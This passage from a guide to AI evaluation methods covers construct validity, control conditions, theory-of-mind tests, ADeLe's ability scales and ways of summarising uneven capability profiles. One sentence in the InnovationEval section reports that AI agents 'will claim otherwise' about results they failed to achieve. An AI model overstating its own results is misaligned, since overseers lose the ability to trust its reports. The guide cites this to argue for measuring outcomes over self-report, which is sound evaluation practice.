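The company has to repeat the check for each new model it grades, whichever subset it uses, because a judge tuned on older models can score newer ones far too high.

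### Waiting for an outcome

Sometimes the answer becomes known later. Once a forecast has come true or failed to, a tester can grade the stated probabilities with the Brier score. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment to see whether it gets the same result. These checks don't depend on a grader's taste or on how well the answer is written.

InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, grades research this way. It asks agents to invent a technique for training models that works as well as one from a recent paper they have never seen. That technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good reason to measure the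 improvement rather than rely on the agent's own report.

The comparison is harsh, however, because the human technique worked well enough to publish, and most researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either. Results from several human teams starting from the same point would be a fairer baseline. A single technique is also a very small sample of research.

Luck is a bigger problem when each decision yields only one result. Suppose one model picks experiments that succeed 60% of the time and another picks ones that succeed 50%. To estimate the difference with a margin of error of 10 points, a tester needs about 190 finished experiments from each. If an experiment takes six months, both models may be obsolete before the results arrive. Testing on past events is quicker, but the model may remember what happened. A sharp drop in accuracy on events after its training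 data ends is a sign of this.

Acting on a judgment can also change the outcome that was supposed to test it. If the manager clears the ramp after reading the warning, the complaints stop and the warning looks unnecessary. A note can also leave something out without anyone ever learning that it mattered.

For the weekly notes, the company could have two managers read 60 weeks of old messages, each week with a note. The model would write half the notes and an experienced employee the other half, without the managers knowing who wrote which. Each manager would first record whether the note was good enough to act on, then check it against a short rubric. Because the messages are old, the company already knows which problems grew and which went away by themselves, so it can see whether the notes the managers liked were the ones that would have helped.

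## Checking that the test measures the ability it names

Even when two managers agree on every grade, a test may measure something other than the ability it names. If a model scores 90% on the booking company's flexibility test, it may be good at following changes of mind, or it may just be good at reading long conversations or have learned that a new time usually follows the word "actually".

Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named ability. One result can't settle this, so a designer collects several kinds of evidence, any of which could count against that reading.

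| Evidence | What the booking company would check | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Item content | Whether the items cover the ways customers change their minds, and little else | Every item uses the same phrasing |
| Agreement with other tests of the ability | Whether models that do well also do well at card sorting | The rankings are unrelated |
| Disagreement with tests of other abilities | Whether a memory test ranks the models differently | The rankings are the same |
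| Resistance to shortcuts | Whether "book the last time mentioned" fails | The rule scores as well as the models |
| Prediction of behaviour elsewhere | Whether high scorers make fewer mistakes with real bookings | Scores and mistakes are unrelated |

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity, and low agreement between tests of different abilities discriminant validity. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) explains why psychologists want results from several independent experiments. Nobody can observe a mental process directly, so every experiment relies on assumptions about how performance reflects it, and these assumptions vary between experiments.

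### How often designers supply the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how benchmark designers handle these questions. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

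| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested terms, such as "harmlessness". The 53.4% figure also comes from a lenient count, which includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

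Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, with an average kappa of 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, this version of kappa would mean they agreed on about 76% of papers. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable than the 47.8% because it's easier to judge whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

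Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim of validity. Two of these are especially useful for checking that a test measures the ability it names. To measure only the phenomenon, the designer of a test that requires a strict answer format should test the format separately, so that formatting mistakes don't count as bad reasoning. When analysing errors, the designer should check whether the failures come from a lack of the named ability. If most of the booking model's errors are misread dates, the test shouldn't be described as measuring flexibility.

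The reviewers apply their checklist to GSM8K and find it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They are more doubtful about using it to test logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires, which is the idea behind ADeLe, described below.

### Tests that agree for the wrong reason

A high correlation between two tests is weak evidence that they measure the same ability, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Two tests that each correlate at 0.8 with general ability will correlate at 0.64 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. If the company's flexibility test correlates at 0.75 with card sorting, and both correlate at 0.8 with general ability, their correlation after adjusting for general ability is only (0.75 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or 0.31.

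Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. The company could write its flexibility test and a memory test both as multiple choice and as full conversation, and give all four versions to 20 models.

| Pair of tests | Result that supports the name | Result that undermines it |
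|---|---|---|
| Flexibility in both formats | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Flexibility and memory in the same format | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Flexibility and memory in different formats | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last column, whether two tests share a format predicts how closely they will agree better than whether they are supposed to measure the same ability. With only twenty models, a correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.90, and a wider one if several of the models came from the same developer.

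In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks that claim to measure similar things, then compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their designers meant different things by the same word. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, rankings were often as similar between groups, such as knowledge and reasoning, as within them. Benchmarks with the same format or task structure sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept.

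BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and accuracy on it is often the only measure of bias that developers report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that this score ranked models more similarly to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve its reported bias score by making the model better at reasoning.

The overlap among capability benchmarks is harder to interpret. The open models alone ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and across that wide a range, scores on almost any two capability tests will correlate. Comparing models of similar overall strength would better test whether knowledge and reasoning can be told apart, and would be closer to the choice a company usually has to make.

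### Control conditions from animal research

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answers, and in other trials kept the horse from seeing the questioner. Hans failed in both cases, because he had been watching for small movements that people made when the taps reached the right number.

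Researchers can't ask an animal how it solved a problem, so they list the simpler ways it could have succeeded, then build a condition in which each of those ways gives the wrong answer. In the guesser–knower task, for example, one person watches someone hide food and another doesn't, and the animal chooses whose pointing to follow. An animal that picks the person who watched may understand that seeing leads to knowing, or it may just prefer whoever stayed in the room. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping both people in the room and covering one person's eyes. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites a study that used this task with dogs.

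The same reasoning applies to language models, though the likely shortcuts are different. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features of benchmark questions can predict the answers. A model may also recognise a famous experiment from its description. *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts published experiments on rodents, makes recognition harder by using the same general instructions throughout and giving the model only a numerical reward as feedback.

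A control condition that removes a shortcut has to be as easy as the original for anyone with the ability. If it is also longer or more confusing, a model may fail for that reason rather than because it relied on the shortcut. The simplest check is to give both versions to people.

### False-belief tests

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with the Sally–Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the basket" has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true. Children typically begin to pass such tests between four and six years old.

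In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski concluded that language models could pass variations of theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the test stories that should not confuse anyone with a theory of mind, and the model failed. In one original story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so someone who reads the label without looking inside will believe it contains chocolate. When the bag was made transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, the model still answered "chocolate".

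Three versions of the marble story show how much testers can learn from such changes. The last three columns show simple rules that don't depend on what Sally knows.

| Story | Right answer | Name the first place | Name the current place | Name the first place if Sally left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne moves the marble while Sally is out | Basket | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Anne moves it while Sally watches | Box | Wrong | Right | Right |
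| Anne moves it while Sally is out, then phones to tell her | Box | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Score | | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Two of these rules would get full marks on a test that used only the original story. With all three versions, an average of 67% would still be no evidence of theory of mind. If the tester gives credit only when a model gets all three versions right, every rule in the table scores zero.

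However, failing a control doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out what went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. They call this a failure of common sense. One could equally say that knowing what others can see is part of theory of mind. The test's designer should decide whether the ability includes this inference before looking at any model's answers.

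Later models did better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a large 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony and other non-literal language. The review warns that the tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data, and cites other work in which large models passed a harder version of the Sally–Anne test but didn't always pass reworded versions. In ADeLe's results, which cover models up to OpenAI's o1, models that reason at length before answering are clearly better at understanding other minds.

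Ullman's alterations have been public for almost four years, so a current model may have been trained on them as well as on the originals. Testing a 2026 model therefore requires new controls, preferably in settings that don't resemble the famous stories. The booking company could describe a couple in which one partner changes the reservation and the other doesn't know, then ask the model when each partner will arrive.

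### Potemkin understanding

A test can also mislead because success means something different for a model than for a person. A person who can explain the rules of a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it wrongly and write bad haikus, so an examiner can find the mistake with one question.

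In their framework, an interpretation of a concept labels every possible example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. A model that can misunderstand concepts in ways people don't may answer every keystone question correctly and still mislabel other examples. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

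Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could use it.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
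| Write an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the yes-or-no task, so that random guessing would score 1. As a result, the task with the fewest wrong answers has the highest reported rate. The reported 0.55 means that models misapplied concepts just over a quarter of the time, not more than half.

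More seriously, the argument depends on an untested claim about people. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) but can't find one in a new game. If people who gave correct definitions misjudged 20% of the examples, their potemkin rate would be 0.40, not far below the models' 0.55. The correct label for some examples was also a matter of opinion. For the psychological biases, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

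Writing and editing also require skills beyond understanding the concept. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't. Mancoridis and colleagues see this pattern as evidence that the model's concepts are incoherent. But GPT-4o may have understood rhyme well enough and failed to apply it while writing, much as a person can know the rules of a haiku and miscount the syllables. A second, automated procedure also found high rates of such failures, even though it can establish only a lower bound.

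All seven models are now old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Whether or not the models "understood" the concepts, they would have scored 94% on a test of definitions but made mistakes in 27% to 40% of the tasks that used those concepts. A company that wants a model to apply its cancellation policy should therefore test it by giving it cases to decide, even if it can explain the policy well.

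### How ADeLe rates items and models

Controls help a designer examine one ability at a time, but a real item usually requires several. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which is meant to measure all of them on common scales. Lexin Zhou, the lead author, also led the 2024 study of errors on easy items. Romero and colleagues later compared the ADeLe scales with human success rates.

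Each of the 18 scales used to rate the items has a rubric that describes its levels, from 0 (not needed at all) to 5 or more, with three examples per level. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science, and two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

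GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, with three people per item, and discussed large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The raters helped write the paper, so outsiders reading the rubrics for the first time might agree less.

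**Drawing a curve for each ability.** The researchers ran 15 models on the items. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science at level 4, for example, they used only items that need natural science at level 4 and no other ability above that level. Otherwise, a model might fail a chemistry item because the logic in it was too hard. They plotted the success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve that falls as the level rises.

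A model's ability score is the demand level at which the curve of its accuracy against demand crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 on natural science, so it should get about half of the items at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its average accuracy on the items used for this curve was 62%. Adding many copies of the level 5 items to the test would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, unlike the results of factor analysis.

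To make sure each curve falls, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight. This assumption affects the best models, because the battery has very few items hard enough to test scores above 5, so those scores depend partly on the artificial point.

### Comparing a model with an item

Suppose the booking company has a profile for its model and wants to know how it will handle a long email thread. Three relatives propose different times, and the model has to work out whose wishes the others will accept. To turn the difference between an ability a and a demand d into a probability, the company can use an S-shaped curve:

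chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.5 × (d − a)))

The 1.5 sets how steeply the curve falls and is invented for this example, as are the ratings.

| | Model's ability | Item's demand | Chance of success on this demand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 3.8 | 3 | 77% |
| Logical reasoning | 4.2 | 2 | 96% |
| Modelling other minds | 3.1 | 4 | 21% |
| Everyday knowledge | 4.5 | 1 | 99% |

The model will probably fail, likely because it can't work out what the relatives think of one another's proposals. If the company asks one relative to confirm the final time, the demand for modelling other minds might fall to 1, and the model's chance of meeting it might rise to 96%. Attention would then be the weakest point, and a shorter thread would help. The company would not have learned to make either change from an overall score of, say, 85%.

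The company needs an error rate below 2.5%. On this curve, a model reaches a 97.5% success rate only when the demand is about 2.4 levels below its ability. With an attention ability of 3.8, the model can therefore be trusted on attention items at level 1.4 or lower, but not at level 3.

Zhou and colleagues use real profiles in the same way to explain why tests of "reasoning" disagree. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on an easier set of olympiad problems and 13.3% on a harder one. Its reasoning abilities were between levels 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item needs levels 0 to 2, while the harder olympiad items need levels of around 4 or 5. The model scored only 59.1% on GPQA, whose items need less reasoning than the easier olympiad set but much more scientific knowledge.

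### What the 88% means

To make predictions, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model instead of using the simple formula above. Each classifier uses an item's 18 ratings and its guessability to estimate the chance that the model will get the item right. Microsoft reports in *ADeLe*, a page announcing the work, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

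The matching number in the paper appears to be 0.882, which is an AUROC (how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones) and not an accuracy. It also comes from new items in familiar tasks. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives the full comparison:

| AUROC of a predictor that uses | GPT-4o, familiar tasks | GPT-4o, new tasks | Average of 15 models, familiar tasks | Average of 15 models, new tasks |
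|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.879 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.852 | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| Only the model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe's ratings did no better than a language model trained on the text of the questions, but on new tasks they did slightly better. When the researchers held back entire benchmarks, ADeLe's average fell to 0.75, but the averages for the other methods fell much further. ADeLe's probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of 0.02 on new tasks compared with 0.075 for the trained language model. Training ADeLe's classifier takes about four seconds per model on a laptop, while the language model needed 300 hours on a graphics processor.

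Good predictions support the ratings as a whole, but they don't show that each rubric measures the ability in its title. According to the preprint, six of the dimensions predict almost as well as all 19. The ADeLe Team says in an explainer that the initial choice of abilities isn't very important as long as someone builds predictive models from them. If quite different lists predict equally well, prediction can't show which list names the abilities correctly, so a designer still needs the other kinds of evidence.

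### What benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers claim. They required a benchmark to have a wide range of levels on each ability it claims to measure (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and a mean below 2 on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. Of the 14 covered in the ADeLe Team's summary, the best, SciBench, measured 40% of the abilities it claimed to, and nine measured none.

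MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation, but its items varied most in how much attention they required, because the model has to find the right numbers in a patient's notes. Items from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, varied mainly in how much everyday knowledge and social science they required.

These verdicts are harsher than the evidence requires. A test in which every item needs logic at level 3 would fail because its levels don't vary, though it could still show whether a model can reason at that level. A test of simple items, like the ones in this reference, would fail because its mean is too low. An unwanted demand, such as everyday knowledge at level 2 in a logic test, does harm only if some of the models can't easily meet it. The ratings are better for finding suspicious demands than for passing or failing a benchmark. A designer can then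 check whether models with weak everyday knowledge do worse on the logic test.

ADeLe also rates three sources of difficulty that have little to do with ability:

- Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item, or something like it, has appeared in books, tests or on the internet. Models may answer familiar items from memory, which makes them look more able than they are.
- Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten simple additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but they give a model ten chances to slip.
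- Unguessability is the chance of being wrong when guessing, so it is 75% for a question with four options. Adding options lowers scores without requiring more ability.

The researchers note that these three features account for an important part of their ability to predict success. Some of ADeLe's predictive power therefore comes from recognising long, unusual or hard-to-guess items, and would remain even if the other rubrics had the wrong names. A designer who compares two abilities should check that the items match on all three features. If the flexibility items are long conversations and the memory items are short questions, a lower flexibility score may only reflect the difference in length.

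### Failures that people find senseless

People wrote ADeLe's rubrics and defined the levels by how many people could solve an item. This should work well when the same things are hard for models and people, but it is less clear that it can capture the failures that make models' abilities seem uneven.

Bhatia's small network is a good test case because it solved scrambled 15 puzzles but failed on a board one move from the solution. Any sensible rubric would rate the nearly finished board as easier, so an S-shaped curve that can only fall as demands rise would predict the most success where the network fails. The network failed because its training data didn't include such boards as starting positions, which has nothing to do with how hard people find them. A rating for atypicality might capture this, but only if the rater knew what the training data contained, since a nearly solved puzzle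 doesn't look unusual to a person.

Zhou and colleagues found that models fail more as demands rise, and an AUROC of 0.88 would be impossible if most failures were unrelated to those demands. But their battery is poorly suited to finding exceptions, because it contains only text and the researchers tried to limit the number of trivial items. For natural science, removing items with a higher demand on another ability left none at levels 0 and 1, so the low end of that curve is an extrapolation. The researchers also warn in the preprint that their results for modelling other minds rest on only about 300 items.

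The levels also don't always match human performance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne story may be level 4 for modelling other minds. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 could solve it, yet most six-year-olds can. Romero and colleagues found that people did better on items with higher social ratings, which points to the same problem. The supplement to the *Nature* paper acknowledges that culture shapes every such list of abilities, partly because its designers want people to understand it.

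A tester can still use the scales to find failures that the scales don't explain. If the method gives a model a 98% chance of success on each of 1,000 items, about 20 failures would be normal, but 60 would mean something is missing from the ratings. The tester should then read the 60 items, check their answer keys and look for what they have in common, before writing new items with and without the suspected feature. Zhou and colleagues designed their list of scales so that others could add to it.

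The new scale could measure something that people can count but that doesn't affect how hard they find the task, such as how many tokens a word is split into or how often a type of puzzle appears in a training set. If such a count predicts a model's failures on new items, it belongs in the profile, although calling it an ability would probably be a mistake.

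## Summarising an uneven profile without hiding it

A profile with 18 scores, like ADeLe's, doesn't fit in a headline or a comparison chart, so people usually reduce it to one number. Every way of doing this loses information, and the best choice depends on how the reader will use the result.

Suppose the booking company knows how reliably two models carry out four parts of its work.

| | Model A | Model B |
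|---|---|---|
| Following changes of mind | 97% | 100% |
| Reading dates and times | 97% | 100% |
| Writing a clear reply | 97% | 100% |
| Applying the cancellation policy | 97% | 88% |
| **Average** | 97% | 97% |
| **Lowest score** | 97% | 88% |
| **Standard deviation** | 0 points | 5.2 points |

The two models have the same average score, but Model A has the higher minimum and the smaller standard deviation. Suppose, though, that every booking needs the first three abilities and only one in 20 involves the cancellation policy. If Model A's errors are independent, it gets everything right in about 91% of bookings. Model B does so in 99.4%, and the company could avoid Model B's remaining mistakes by sending cancellations to a person.

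If every booking involved the policy, Model B would succeed 88% of the time and Model A between 88% and 97%, depending on how much its errors overlap. The company cannot work out which situation it is in from any of the three summaries; it needs the four scores and the share of bookings that require each ability.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It averages performance across ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

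| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

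The paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Graders use the best tests available and their own judgment, so two careful graders could arrive at different totals. In August 2026, the project's website still listed only these two models, so the 57% is a 2025 model's score and is weak evidence about current ones.

Equal weights still depend on how the designer divides up the abilities. Memory appears three times in the list, so it gets 30 points, while reasoning gets 10. If the three kinds of memory shared one entry, GPT-5 would score 65% and GPT-4 29%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the underlying theory of human abilities is fixed, but designers choose the weights and how to combine the scores, and should disclose those choices. The AGI paper acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable.

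A more basic objection is that an average lets strengths make up for gaps. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that earns nine points for speed but can't retain anything from one session to the next. The AGI paper recommends reporting the whole profile because a system could score 90% on the paper's own total and still have a kind of amnesia.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter summary based on the power mean:

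M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the separate scores. When p is 1, M_p is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more influence, and as p approaches 0 the result becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the AGI paper) to 24%.

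This approach handles zeros badly. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, about a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If it had scored 1% on memory storage instead of zero, the mean would have been about 39%, so one lucky answer in a hundred could more than double the result. Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. But that is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities.

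### When the weakest ability sets the limit

How much a low score should count depends partly on how abilities combine in real tasks, which can be studied empirically. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied seven abilities and seven common pairs of them. The abilities were English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, using tools and handling long texts. A request to explain the trend in Tokyo's rainfall over the past ten years, for instance, requires both a web search and reasoning.

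Expert annotators wrote 100 prompts for each ability and each pair, or 1,400 in all. GPT-4o then graded answers from 17 models, guided by three sample answers to each prompt and the experts' ratings and explanations.

In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two abilities in a pair differed by more than three points out of 100. In 38 of these cases, the model's score on tasks that needed both abilities was lower than either separate score. In the other 20, it fell between the two but closer to the lower one. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.8 on reasoning and 51.0 on images, an average of 53.9, but only 49.9 on tasks that needed both.

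This is decent evidence against averaging, but part of the result comes from the test's design. Two of the seven pairs are reasoning and image prompts translated into Spanish. Nearly every model was better at Spanish than at reasoning or images, so a combined score close to the score for the weaker ability may only mean that translation made little difference. Prompts that combine abilities may also be harder in other ways, although the researchers tried to keep the difficulty constant. When Claude did the grading, the combined scores clustered slightly above the scores for the weaker ability instead of slightly below them.

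Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve one ability at a time by adding instructions to the prompt. Instructions about images raised Claude 3 Haiku's image score by 3.7 points and its image reasoning score by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points, but its image score fell slightly and its image reasoning score fell by 3.5.

The pattern was less clear for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its image score rose by 6.2 points with no gain on image reasoning, perhaps because its reasoning score had dropped by 3.3 points. Each score is based on only 100 prompts, so some of these changes may be noise. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

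For a task that needs several abilities at once, the lowest score is still a better guide than the average. But it is a poor guide to tasks that don't need the weak ability, as Model B's bookings show.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose measuring the unevenness itself. For each task, they first work out how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the human average:

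z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

To stop a few extreme results from dominating, they limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, which statisticians call clipping. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √(Σ(z − z̄)² ÷ N)

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. The researchers illustrate it with their comparison of two Gemini models. People averaged 6.24 out of 15 in the mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the visual puzzles, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to hypothetical models.

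| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect on both | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Perfect on the puzzles, 11.7 out of 15 in mathematics | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 |

The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 reflects a real improvement on the puzzles. But a model that answers everything correctly still has a J of 0.47, because the mathematics competition leaves more room above the human average than the puzzles do. If a model is perfect on the puzzles, its J can reach zero only if it gets some of the mathematics wrong. A tester should therefore calculate J for a perfect model before deciding that a real one is uneven.

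Clipping can hide large differences. If a model is 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 40 above them at another, both z-scores become 3 and J is zero. Clipping can also hide differences between models on skills that nearly everyone has. Suppose adults average 98% at counting objects, with a standard deviation of two points. A model that scores 92% and one that scores 20% both get a z-score of −3. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human percentile or using medians, which are less sensitive to extreme values.

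J also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the tester added eight more mathematics competitions on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well, its J would drop from 1.50 to 0.90. That drop is as large as the difference between the two Gemini models, even though the model itself would not have changed. A tester could use a task list as short as the ten to twenty broad categories of human ability or as long as a European catalogue of about 14,000 job skills.

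J also depends on which people the model is compared with. If they were ordinary adults instead of experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would give it a J of about 2.

Zero is also a strange target, because it describes a test-taker who differs from the average person by the same amount on every test, and few people do. If the two tests had a correlation of 0.5 among people and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 7% of people would have a J of at least 0.91, and about one in 400 would have a J of at least 1.50. Comparing a model's J with the range found among people is more informative than reporting J alone, though the tester needs data on people who took both tests.

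Measurement error makes any profile look more uneven than it is, and it can make a ranking of models by jaggedness unreliable. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measured a different kind of jaggedness in strategic games, namely how far a model's strength in each game departs from what its results in similar games predict. The researchers randomly split each game's results in half and ranked nine models by jaggedness on each half. The two rankings correlated at only 0.57.

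### Why benchmark scores rise together

Although models' abilities are uneven, their scores on one benchmark predict their scores on others surprisingly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was only slightly lower for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than for those in the same category (0.79).

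Researchers study such correlations with factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which models differ most. This sum is the first component, and its size is the share of all the variation in scores that it accounts for. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, and each is rescaled to the same spread, the first component's share is:

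(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If every pair of 12 benchmarks has a correlation of 0.73, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in scores. If the correlations are 0.5, it explains 54%. A large first component therefore mostly restates the fact that the benchmarks correlate strongly.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The researchers found only one narrower ability beneath it, which combined knowledge with reading, instead of the four they had expected. They warn that the general factor may look stronger than it is because the tests covered a narrow range and included nothing spatial.

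Other analyses have produced quite different percentages. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of this reflects progress over time, since newer models are better than older ones at everything. After Krakauer removed the time trend, the share fell to 77%. It was 64% among the newest models on a set of four benchmarks, but that group had only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

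Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is not evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor, as he takes it to be, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. The pattern of individual correlations is more interesting, because scores in hard mathematics and hard science were still positively correlated, as were scores in school arithmetic and coding.

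In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

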